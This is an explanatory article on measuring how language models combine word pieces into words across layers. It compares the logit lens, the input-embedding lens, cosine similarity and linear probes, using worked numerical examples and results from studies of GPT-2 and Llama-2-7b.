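# Logit lens, cosine similarity and probes: measuring how a language model turns tokens into words across its layers

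## How word pieces become words inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or a single character. The network holds a long list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to work out what these numbers represent, including whether they represent whole words. A rare word enters the network in pieces, but some layers later, the numbers at its last piece often behave much as if the whole word had entered as one token.

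Several measures track this change. The logit lens decodes the numbers with the model's own output vocabulary. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen property from the numbers. These and related measures sometimes give different results for when a word has formed, partly because they measure different things.

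### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces before the network processes it, using a vocabulary fixed before training. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, based on statistics rather than meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness", of which only "un" is a meaningful unit in English.

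*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two pieces but "hawaii" into four.

A tokenizer normally splits a given string in one fixed way, though many other splits would spell the same string. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler". If the standard split is "sam" and "pler", the tokens "s", "ample" and "r" are still a legal way to spell the word. Experimenters often use these alternative splits.

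### The path through the network

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, from a table called the input embedding matrix, E. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. In Llama-2-7b, it has about 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. At this point, the vector for "appiness" is the same whatever tokens come before it.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. If h is the vector at one position, a typical layer does this:

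a = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

new h = a + feed-forward(a)

The attention block is the only part that moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The feed-forward block (often called the MLP) works on one position at a time. Both blocks first rescale their input, which the two lines don't show. The vector at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state. Because layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, researchers also use the term residual stream.

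After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the hidden state. The network then takes the dot product of the result with every row of a second table, the unembedding matrix U, which gives one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, gives the example of the text "Miles Davis plays the", after which "trumpet" gets a high score.

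E and U have the same shape, and some models use a single table for both, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) does this, while Llama-2-7b keeps two tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that a shared table comes to resemble an output table more than an input table.

### Why the last piece matters

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the network processes un, it has no access to h or appiness, and un could also be the start of "unfair" or "unhurt". The h narrows the possibilities a little. The hidden state at appiness, the last piece, is the first place where the network can combine all three pieces into the whole word.

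Feucht and colleagues make the same point about names. A model cannot fill in facts about Seattle at "Space", before it reaches "Needle", because "Space" might begin "Space Station". They note, however, that a model may identify the Eiffel Tower after only "The", "E" and "iff", because the name is famous and context helps.

In detokenization, a model combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. (In software, the same term means the simpler operation of turning tokens back into text.) Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term to the 2022 discovery of neurons that respond to "Libertarian" when it is split into two pieces. Detokenization has since become the first step in a wider hypothesis about stages of inference, in which early layers turn tokens into an inner vocabulary of words and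 names that later layers work with. Kaplan and colleagues propose that, roughly, attention gathers information from the earlier pieces at the position of the last one, and feed-forward blocks then produce the representation of the word.

Experiments on detokenization use either split words or multi-token words. A split word has its own vocabulary token, but the experimenter feeds it in as several pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split "table" into "ta" and "ble". A multi-token word, such as "unhappiness" above, has no token of its own, so the model always receives it in pieces. Split words are convenient because experimenters can compare the result with the model's vector for the intact word. But they are artificial, since a model seldom receives "table" as "ta" and "ble". In practice, detokenization matters for multi-token words, which have no whole-word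 vector for comparison.

### Which word is here, and which comes next

A hidden state is also used to predict the next token, which complicates every attempt to read a word from it. The state at position *i* starts at the bottom of the stack as the vector of the token there, and by the top it has to yield a prediction of the token at position *i* + 1. In "she set the table for six", the state at "table" starts as the vector of "table" and should end up predicting "for".

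The blogger nostalgebraist, whose post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the logit lens, described this as a trade-off, because the more layers a model uses for something that looks like the current token, the fewer it has left for turning it into the next one. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) had described language models as losing information about the past and building up predictions from the bottom layers to the top. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) argues that any model of this type must switch from the current token to the next at some depth, even if the change is gradual and has no sharp location.

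The layer at which word pieces become words seems to depend on the measurement method. Using the logit lens, nostalgebraist saw the input almost disappear from GPT-2 after the first layer. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) used trained probes and found that a standard model's states retained information about the previous token until the last two layers.

Identifying the present word and predicting the next one are therefore separate tasks, and a measure of one can be mistaken for a measure of the other. Scoring a hidden state against U tests which word it predicts next, while scoring it against E tests which word it represents now. If "table" fades from the state at "table" in the upper layers, the model may still have formed the word, used it and then begun to predict the next word, "for".

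### Four claims in one sentence

If someone feeds a model "table" as the tokens "ta" and "ble" and reports that the model "has formed the word by layer 5", that claim could mean at least four things.

It could mean that some decoder can recover the word "table" from the hidden state at "ble" after layer 5. This is a weak claim, because it would be true even if the state only stored that the current token is "ble" and that "ta" came before it. The decoder could then join the pieces itself.

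A stronger claim, about format, is that the state resembles the vector that the model has for "table" as a single token. That vector can be either the row for "table" in E or the hidden state that the intact word produces at the same depth. A state that only held the two pieces side by side would not normally resemble it. But resemblance is a matter of degree, and later layers may respond to the part of the state that does not match. A poor match does not rule out a word representation either. Busigin and Pinter, who measure detokenization with this kind of comparison, concede that a model could represent the word in a different geometry and still use it perfectly well.

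The third reading is that the model continues the text as if it had read the whole word. Busigin and Pinter report that Llama-2-7b continues ad + vanced sensibly, with words like "technology", but continues advance + d with "raft", apparently treating the d as the start of a new word. Most people ultimately care about this behavior, but a sensible continuation does not show that the word was complete at ble, or by layer 5, because later layers and later positions can still attend to ta and ble separately.

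Finally, the representation at this position after this layer is used if later layers compute with it. According to course notes from Northeastern, content that a researcher decodes from a hidden state may be a by-product that plays no part in the computation. Ruling this out requires an intervention, in which the researcher removes or replaces the representation and checks how the output changes. If later layers do use the representation, some decoder must be able to find the information in it, though perhaps not the one the researcher tried.

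### Harding's criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over what it takes for a brain state to represent something. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns that debate into tests for language models, based on three criteria: Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

The Information criterion requires that hidden states carry information about a property *Z* (here, which word the pieces spell). This is measured by mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the state and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A trained probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, because its expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h). A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that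 it is absent. Harding cautions that a single vector carries information only as part of a pattern of vectors across many inputs, and relative to some way of decoding them, so "this state contains 'table'" is shorthand for a claim about a whole family of states.

Use requires that the model draw on the information in doing its task. The test is to change the hidden state so that it carries less information about *Z*, leave everything else in it alone, and see whether the output gets worse. Reducing that information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers decode a state. Harding therefore uses probes in their place, provided the probes succeed and are plausible substitutes, for instance no more complex than what the later layers could compute. Leaving everything else alone is also hard, because one vector carries many properties at once. In Harding's example, a model has to choose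 between "wave" and "waves" after "The man with the children". An edit meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's parse of the sentence, and the resulting mistake would look like proof that the model had used number. Similarly, an edit that removes "table" could also remove "noun" or "furniture".

A state can misrepresent the input only if later layers can use it as a sign of a property the input doesn't have, and correcting the state would improve the output. The advance + d case may be an example. If moving the state toward "advanced" restored sensible continuations, we could say that the model had misrepresented the word, not just that it had no representation of it.

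Harding's Information test corresponds to the claim that a word is recoverable, and the Use test to the claim that later layers rely on it. Neither test requires a particular format, as long as the later layers can use it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives more attention to behavior. Its four conditions require that a state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to exploit that information, that exploiting it enable robust behavior related to the feature, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody's navigation depends on that information.

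### From words to concepts

All four claims carry over to concepts, with some loss of precision. Feucht and colleagues already extend the idea of a vocabulary item to names like "Neil Young" and idioms like "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from their parts. A concept is broader still, since "dog", "hound" and "the animal that barks" all express roughly the same one. That concept is recoverable if a decoder can pick out the states where the text concerns dogs, whatever the wording. The format claim is harder to apply because E and U have rows for tokens but none for concepts, so the researcher has to choose a stand-in, such as a direction that many dog-related states share. The behavioral claim is that the model draws appropriate inferences about dogs, which spelling out "dog" does not establish. The claim about use is that removing the representation makes those inferences worse.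 Yetman stays neutral on whether a representation that met all these conditions would be a concept in the philosopher's full sense.

### What "layer 5" refers to

Authors number layers differently. Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second layer, and the state that enters Layer 0 is the token embedding. Feucht and colleagues also call the first layer 0, and they number the embedding −1. Nostalgebraist's plots number the 48 blocks of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47. Other authors reserve 0 for the embedding, so their first layer is 1. A difference of one hardly matters at layer 20, but much of detokenization happens within the first few layers, where it can affect whether two findings agree. The sections below therefore state the convention behind each layer number.

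## What each measure computes

The logit lens, the input-embedding lens, cosine similarity and the linear probe all score a hidden state h against a set of reference vectors. Each reference vector has a label, such as a token, and the researcher reports the label with the highest score, the top few labels, or the score itself. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe the two lenses this way and note that each is in effect a linear probe with weights taken from the model's own tables. They then add a lens of their own.

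| Measure | Reference vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Input-embedding lens | rows of E, one per token | usually cosine |
| Logit lens | rows of U, one per token | dot product, after the final normalization |
| Cosine between states | hidden states from other inputs or layers | cosine |
| Linear probe | learned weights, one vector per class | dot product plus a learned constant |

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). The two scores can rank different words first for the same state and reference vectors.

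### From logits to cosines

A state from the middle of the network differs from the final state by whatever the remaining layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the logit lens as the model's output formula with those additions set to zero, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make from the middle state alone.

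Before the state meets U, it passes through the final normalization, which comes in two common forms. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called the gain. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the entries from every entry (centring), divides by their standard deviation, applies the gain and adds a learned bias. Call the result n. For a token whose row in U is u,

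logit = u · n = |u| × |n| × cos(u, n)

where |u| and |n| are lengths. This is just the definition of cosine, rearranged. The length of n is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so it cannot affect their order. The logit lens therefore ranks tokens by |u| × cos(u, n), while cosine similarity with the raw state ranks them by cos(u, h).

For a single state, the two measures can rank tokens differently only because some token vectors are longer than others or because n may point in a different direction from h. Dividing by the root mean square does not change the direction, but the gain, the centring and the bias each can. The length of h does not affect either measure.

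### A worked example

Suppose a model has two dimensions, RMSNorm and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cats" = (1, 1) and "the" = (3, 0.5). The hidden state h = (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged if both gains are 1.

| | "cats" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, gain (1, 1) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Cosine with h | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Logit, gain (0.2, 1.8) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

"The" has the highest logit, while "cats" has the highest cosine similarity. The vector for "the" is about 3.04 long, compared with 1.41 for "cats", and this extra length more than offsets its larger angle to the state. Both rankings are correct, since the model would favor "the" if it stopped here and the state points exactly along the vector for "cats".

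With a gain of (0.2, 1.8), the normalized state becomes (0.2, 1.8). This shrinks the entry that "the" depends on, and the logits change to 2.0 for "cats" and 1.5 for "the", so "cats" now leads on both measures. The cosines with the raw state don't change, because they don't involve the gain. A researcher who took the cosine after the normalization would get 0.78 for "cats" and 0.27 for "the". Two studies can therefore both report "cosine similarity with U" for different calculations.

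### Rank, probability and top-1 match

Researchers report logit-lens results as a token's rank, its probability, or a top-1 match, which records only whether the right token ranked first. With the original logits of 2 and 3.5, softmax gives "cats" 18% and "the" 82%. If both gains were 2 instead of 1, the logits would be 4 and 7, and "cats" would fall to 5%, but its rank and the direction of the state would stay the same. A token's probability can therefore drop from one layer to the next only because the gap between the logits has widened.

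When the vocabulary is large, a token can rank first and still have a very low probability. Suppose one token's logit is 1 higher than those of the other 31,999, which are all equal. That token counts as a top-1 match, yet its probability is below 0.01%. A token with a probability of 49% scores zero on the same measure if another token has 51%, which is the same score a token ranked 30,000th would get.

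*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the logit lens to Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". On all five types of prompt, the top-1 match was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A steady climb by the right token from rank 100,000 to rank 2, and then to first place, would produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't establish that the token appeared suddenly in those later layers.

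Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the state before U reads it. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," accuracy then passed 90% by layer 5. The information needed for the answer was there early, but not in a form that U could read. (A trained network may also work out part of the answer itself, which is why probes need controls.)

The logit lens also favors some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. At most layers, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Billa attributes stray matches of 1 to 3% to token-frequency biases in U, and therefore counts an answer as emerged only when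 the match passes 10%. In a study of word formation, a sensible check would be to measure how often the target word ranks first in unrelated text.

Part of such a bias can come from an offset that all hidden states share. If we ignore normalization and write each state as a common vector m plus an individual part d, a token's score is u · m + u · d. The term u · m is the same in every context, so it consistently favors some tokens over others. A shared offset distorts cosine similarity more than it distorts these scores.

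### Shared offsets and dominant dimensions

The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. If we add (10, 0) to both, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. The difference between them is still (0, 2), but the cosine now almost entirely reflects the component they share.

More generally, if the individual parts of the states have a typical length s, are unrelated to each other and are perpendicular to the shared offset m, the average cosine between two random states is about |m|² / (|m|² + s²). This is 0.99 when the offset is ten times as long as the individual parts, and about 0.6 when it is only 1.2 times as long.

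*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found averages of this size in real models. In the smallest GPT-2, counting the embedding as layer 0, randomly chosen words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in layer 12, the last. This crowding into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy, and it changes what a single cosine value means. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" would normally suggest that the model treats them alike, but if random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than an average pair of random words.

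To correct for this, Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity of random pairs at each layer and subtracted it. The result shows whether a value is above chance, but the subtraction does not undo the compression. In the example above, it would turn 0.98 into about −0.01, even though the individual parts point in opposite directions.

The crowding often comes from very few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions supplied about 97% of the average cosine. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another early language model, a single dimension supplied more than 99%. In the older Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share from any one dimension was 3%.

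A dimension that was large but constant would raise every cosine but leave the order of the pairs much the same. So Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well cosines computed from the remaining dimensions predicted the original ones. After they removed three dimensions from the last layer of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 23% of the variance in the originals. In the last layer of XLNet, after they removed one dimension, the new cosines explained only 3%. Most of the pairs that had looked similar no longer did once that dimension was removed.

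One way to test whether cosine similarity reflects what a model uses is to set individual dimensions to zero inside the model and measure how much its predictions change. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity in the last layer changed the predictions very little, so cosine similarity in that layer mostly measured something the output hardly depended on.

These dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, against 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. In an experiment with split words, "table" may enter alone as the first token, while "ta" and "ble" enter as the first and second. A low cosine between the states at "table" and "ble" could then reflect their different positions rather than the word. Placing other text in front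 of both versions avoids this problem.

### How far the problem extends

Models newer than GPT-2 and XLNet vary a good deal. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models and found entries as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40. A few directions accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but the variance was less concentrated in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. A cosine threshold that works in one model family may therefore mean little in another.

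A model may depend on its unusually large dimensions. Belrose and colleagues found two that dominated the variation among hidden states in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onward, and they cite earlier work in which removing an outlier direction badly damaged a model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to eliminate the outliers by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel used only to produce the output. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made it stronger. Researchers who read hidden states will probably have to keep correcting for such dimensions.

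The baseline also depends on which vectors one compares. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for the averaged token outputs.

Even within one layer, a single baseline may not suit every word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments, even after controlling for words with several meanings. A researcher comparing common split words with rare multi-token words could therefore mistake an effect of frequency for a difference in how well the model has formed the words.

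### Centring, standardizing and whitening

The simplest remedy is to estimate the average state μ from a large sample of text and subtract it before taking the cosine. In the two-dimensional example, this removes (10, 0) and restores the cosine of −1. (It is a different operation from the centring inside LayerNorm, which subtracts the average entry of one vector.) Standardizing goes a step further and divides each dimension by its standard deviation σ across the sample:

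z = (h − μ) / σ

Whitening replaces that division with multiplication by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. It removes correlations between dimensions as well as differences in their spread.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Standardizing worked best, with consistent gains except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary too much for a shift to correct them. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardizing. Removing the directions of greatest variance generally helped too, but similarities in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, still matched the human ratings poorly.

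The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning badly, but after correction for the dominant dimensions they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. A drop in cosine similarity toward the last layers is therefore weak evidence that the network represents a word less strongly there, unless the researcher has corrected for those dimensions.

The mean and spread depend on the background sample, so a sample of word-final positions will give different values from a sample of all positions. Whitening also scales up directions with almost no variance until they vary as much as the rest, which can amplify noise. For states with 4,096 entries, it requires estimating more than eight million variances and covariances.

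Another approach leaves the vectors unchanged and calibrates the cutoff. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what two neighboring layers of a Llama model add to a state, and treats a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that the later layer is undoing the earlier one's work. To see how often chance would produce such a value, the researchers computed cosines between additions from different tokens. These averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean. The textbook calculation, which assumes random directions in 4,096 dimensions, gives a standard deviation of only 1/64, or about 0.016, and would put the same cutoff about six standard deviations below the mean.

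### What a linear probe does differently

A linear probe corrects for much of this during training. Li and Subramani use a version whose weights have an exact formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is a hidden state, and Y records each state's class. The product XᵀY adds up the states in each class, which by itself would give a reference vector close to the class average. The factor in front then shrinks the directions in which the states vary a lot, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. If the states average zero and λ is small, this is much like comparing each state with the class averages after whitening.

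A probe can identify a word from a direction that contributes almost nothing to the cosine. Suppose one dimension varies between −100 and 100 with the position in the text, and another is 1 for "table" and −1 for other words. The cosine would mostly reflect position, but a probe could still use the second dimension to detect "table". The probe's success would show that the word can be recovered from the state, but not what format it is stored in, because the state need not resemble the model's vector for "table".

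A probe's weights don't represent a typical hidden state either. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probe weights and hidden states are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If you multiply one dimension of the state by ten, you must divide the matching weight by ten to keep the probe's score the same. Changing the units of a dimension can therefore change the cosine between the weights and a state, even though the score stays the same.

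### Why this inner product?

All of this assumes that the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training for next-token prediction does not determine whether it is. For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, we can replace each token vector u with Au + β and each final, normalized state n with A⁻ᵀn (A inverted and transposed) without changing any probability. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and β adds the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores. The angles between vectors, however, can change almost arbitrarily.

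This happens in the "cats" and "the" example if, with both gains at 1, we subtract the average of the two token vectors, (2, 0.75), from each. The rows become (−1, 0.25) and (1, −0.25), and the logits become −0.75 and 0.75. The gap between the logits is still 1.5, so the probabilities are still 18% and 82%. But the cosines with h are now −0.51 for "cats" and 0.51 for "the", so the cosine ranking is reversed.

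The gain causes a similar problem. Some interpretability software multiplies the gain into U when it loads a model and sets the gain to 1, which doesn't change what the model computes. With a gain of (0.2, 1.8), the logits remain 2.0 and 1.5, but the cosines between h and the rows of U change from 1.00 and 0.81 to 0.78 and 0.98, so the order flips here too.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved a related result for simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Under one common training objective, the embedding dimensions can be rescaled freely without changing any recommendation, and one choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Under another objective, which penalizes the size of the model's two tables of embeddings separately, the cosines are unique but not necessarily meaningful.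 The proofs do not cover deep networks, though Steck and colleagues expect the problem there to be similar or worse.

Cosines between two hidden states are better justified than cosines between a state and a row of U. Yao and colleagues show that rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosine but general stretching does not, and they ask which changes of coordinates a network's architecture permits. In the residual stream, RMSNorm divides by a Euclidean length, so a general stretch there would change what the model computes. LayerNorm, however, subtracts the average entry, so adding the same number to every entry of a GPT-2 state changes the cosine without affecting anything downstream. Inside the attention blocks, where the model compares query and key vectors, the architecture permits much more general stretches, so cosines are less meaningful there.

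One response to the ambiguity is to choose the inner product on principle. Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, lie at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the rows of U:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

This is equivalent to whitening the token vectors and then using the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same construction, which places centred and transformed token vectors in the same space as suitably transformed states. In Llama-2-7b, Park and colleagues found that most pairs among 27 concepts were close to right angles. Their principle leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of them to 1 because they had no reason to prefer other values. Their study covers only the final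 state and U, so using this inner product at layer 5 requires a further assumption.

The right angles may be weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not appear. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, and whitening can add to the effect. If a method finds right angles between arbitrary groups of words, those angles are not evidence that it has found the model's own concepts.

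*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that ordinary Euclidean angles work better than the ambiguity suggests because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to reach solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles. That would explain why plain cosine is often useful in practice. Because this is only a tendency, it has to be checked in each model. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but want to see them recur across training runs before anyone generalizes.

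If the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", it remains parallel after any invertible linear map. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same distributions or in none of them. A cosine of 0.8, however, can change under an invertible linear map and can differ between models that produce the same distributions.

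In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose treating two final states as close if their output distributions are close. For a small step δ, the difference between the distributions is roughly ½ δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. If "cats" and "the" are equally likely, a step along the line between their vectors changes the distribution a lot, but if the model is almost certain of "the", the same step barely changes it. No single cosine can capture this, because the important directions change with the state. However, this measure compares only what the model predicts next, so two states at different words can count as close.

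### When E and U are the same table

In a model with tied embeddings, the input-embedding lens and the logit lens use the same reference vectors, so they differ only in how the score treats token-vector lengths and the final normalization. Tying also removes some of the freedom to change U described above. Adding a constant to every row of U would also add it to every row of E, which changes the network's input. Multiplying the gain into U would make U differ from E, so the two would no longer be tied.

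At the bottom of a tied model, the logit lens can return a token other than the input, even though the state there starts as the input token's own row. In the example, the state h = (1, 1) is identical to the row for "cats", so its cosine with that row is 1.00, the highest possible. With both gains at 1, "the" still has the higher logit because its vector is longer.

Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top logit-lens token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Both models use tied embeddings, but this is at most part of the explanation, because GPT-2 also uses them and nostalgebraist found that its input almost disappeared after the first layer.

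In an untied model such as Llama-2-7b, a token's row in U need not resemble its row in E, so the state for "table" can match its row in E perfectly while the logit lens returns an unrelated token. Before the first layer, a word that enters as a single token has a cosine of 1 with its own row in E, so we learn nothing about the model from a perfect retrieval rate there. A split word gives a more useful baseline. If "table" is split so that its last token is "ble", the state at that token starts as the row for "ble", and any later movement toward the row for "table" must come from the layers.

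## Reading words with the model's own vocabulary vectors

The logit lens began as a way to watch predictions form. For the post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and used the table that produces the model's final output to decode hidden states from layers throughout the network. This GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

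In the lowest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a crude guess about what came next. In higher layers, it was more often a word of the right kind, which later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers gave "oreceptor", but the final output was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", some layers gave "million" and later ones gave a comma. In most cases, the model's final top token already ranked high by the middle layers.

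The early guesses "almost never look like the input", nostalgebraist wrote. After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to mostly resemble the input and late layers to mostly resemble the output, with a gradual change in between.

In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist qualifies this. The comparison used KL divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and can change when they are swapped. Two readers suggested also measuring the gap starting from the input, and the jump after the first layer was then far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, which a top-1 match would have missed. Its rank depended on context, since three commas in the same passage followed very different paths.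 In a text that used the rare word "plasma" and later repeated it, the first "plasma" kept a strikingly high rank through the layers.

### Why the output table is the wrong one

U scores the next word, so it is a poor choice for detecting which word is present. Suppose the input is "The cats are asleep", with "cats" split into "ca" and "ts". The word "cats" seldom follows itself, so its score at "ts" could be low whether or not the model has combined the two tokens into the word.

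In a model with separate tables, training shapes the two rows for "cats" differently. The row in U has to produce a high score at positions just before "cats". The first layer receives the row in E at "cats" itself, so the rest of the network learns to work from that row. If the network combines "ca" and "ts" into a vector it can treat as "cats", the row in E is the natural one to compare that vector with.

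Switching tables matters for a model like Llama-2-7b but makes little difference in GPT-2, which has only one.

Neither lens is guaranteed to work in the middle of a network. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, keeping all the information while the decoded tokens made no sense. This is less likely because each layer adds to the state, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few big ones. We can therefore expect a lens to work often, but not necessarily at any particular layer. Failing to find a word is only weak evidence that the word is absent. Finding one is stronger evidence that it is present, because nobody trained the lens to find it.

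### Split words in Llama-2-7b

Kaplan and colleagues used the input-embedding lens to test whether models reassemble split words. They took single-token words longer than three characters from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split each word at random into two to five smaller tokens, fed these to the model, and compared the hidden state at the last token with the rows of E. A word counted as retrieved if its own row was the closest match. They ran this test at every layer of Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

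The retrieval rate starts at essentially zero because the state at "ts" begins as the row for "ts". A random guess among Llama-2-7b's roughly 32,000 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time.

Kaplan and colleagues report that in Llama-2-7b the retrieval rate is high from layer 8, peaks at more than 80% in layer 15 and then declines. In their caption for the same curve, however, the rise begins after layer 4 and the peak is at layers 16 to 17. They describe hidden states up to layer 32 in this 32-layer model, so their layer 15 appears to be the state after the fifteenth layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern, with different peak rates.

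This is good evidence for the claim about format, since the input-embedding lens has no trained parts of its own that could join "ca" and "ts". However, a row can rank first with a cosine of only 0.2 if all the others are lower, so the retrieval rate doesn't measure how much of the state at "ts" is "cats".

The lens retrieved 93.2% of the split words in at least one layer, but just over 80% at layer 15, the best single layer. At least 13% of the words it ever retrieved were therefore missing at layer 15, either because they had not yet appeared or because they had already faded. A claim that words form "by layer 15" should be based on the share retrieved in at least one layer up to 15. That share cannot fall with depth, whereas the rate at layer 15 alone can fall even if the model formed every word earlier.

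Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the decline after layer 15 may reflect the shift toward predicting the next token. That fits what we know about these models, but the curve alone doesn't show whether the model is making that shift, losing the word, or keeping the word in different coordinates. It would help to plot the same curve for words that enter as a single token. If the state at an intact "cats" also moves away from its row in E after layer 15, splitting doesn't explain the decline.

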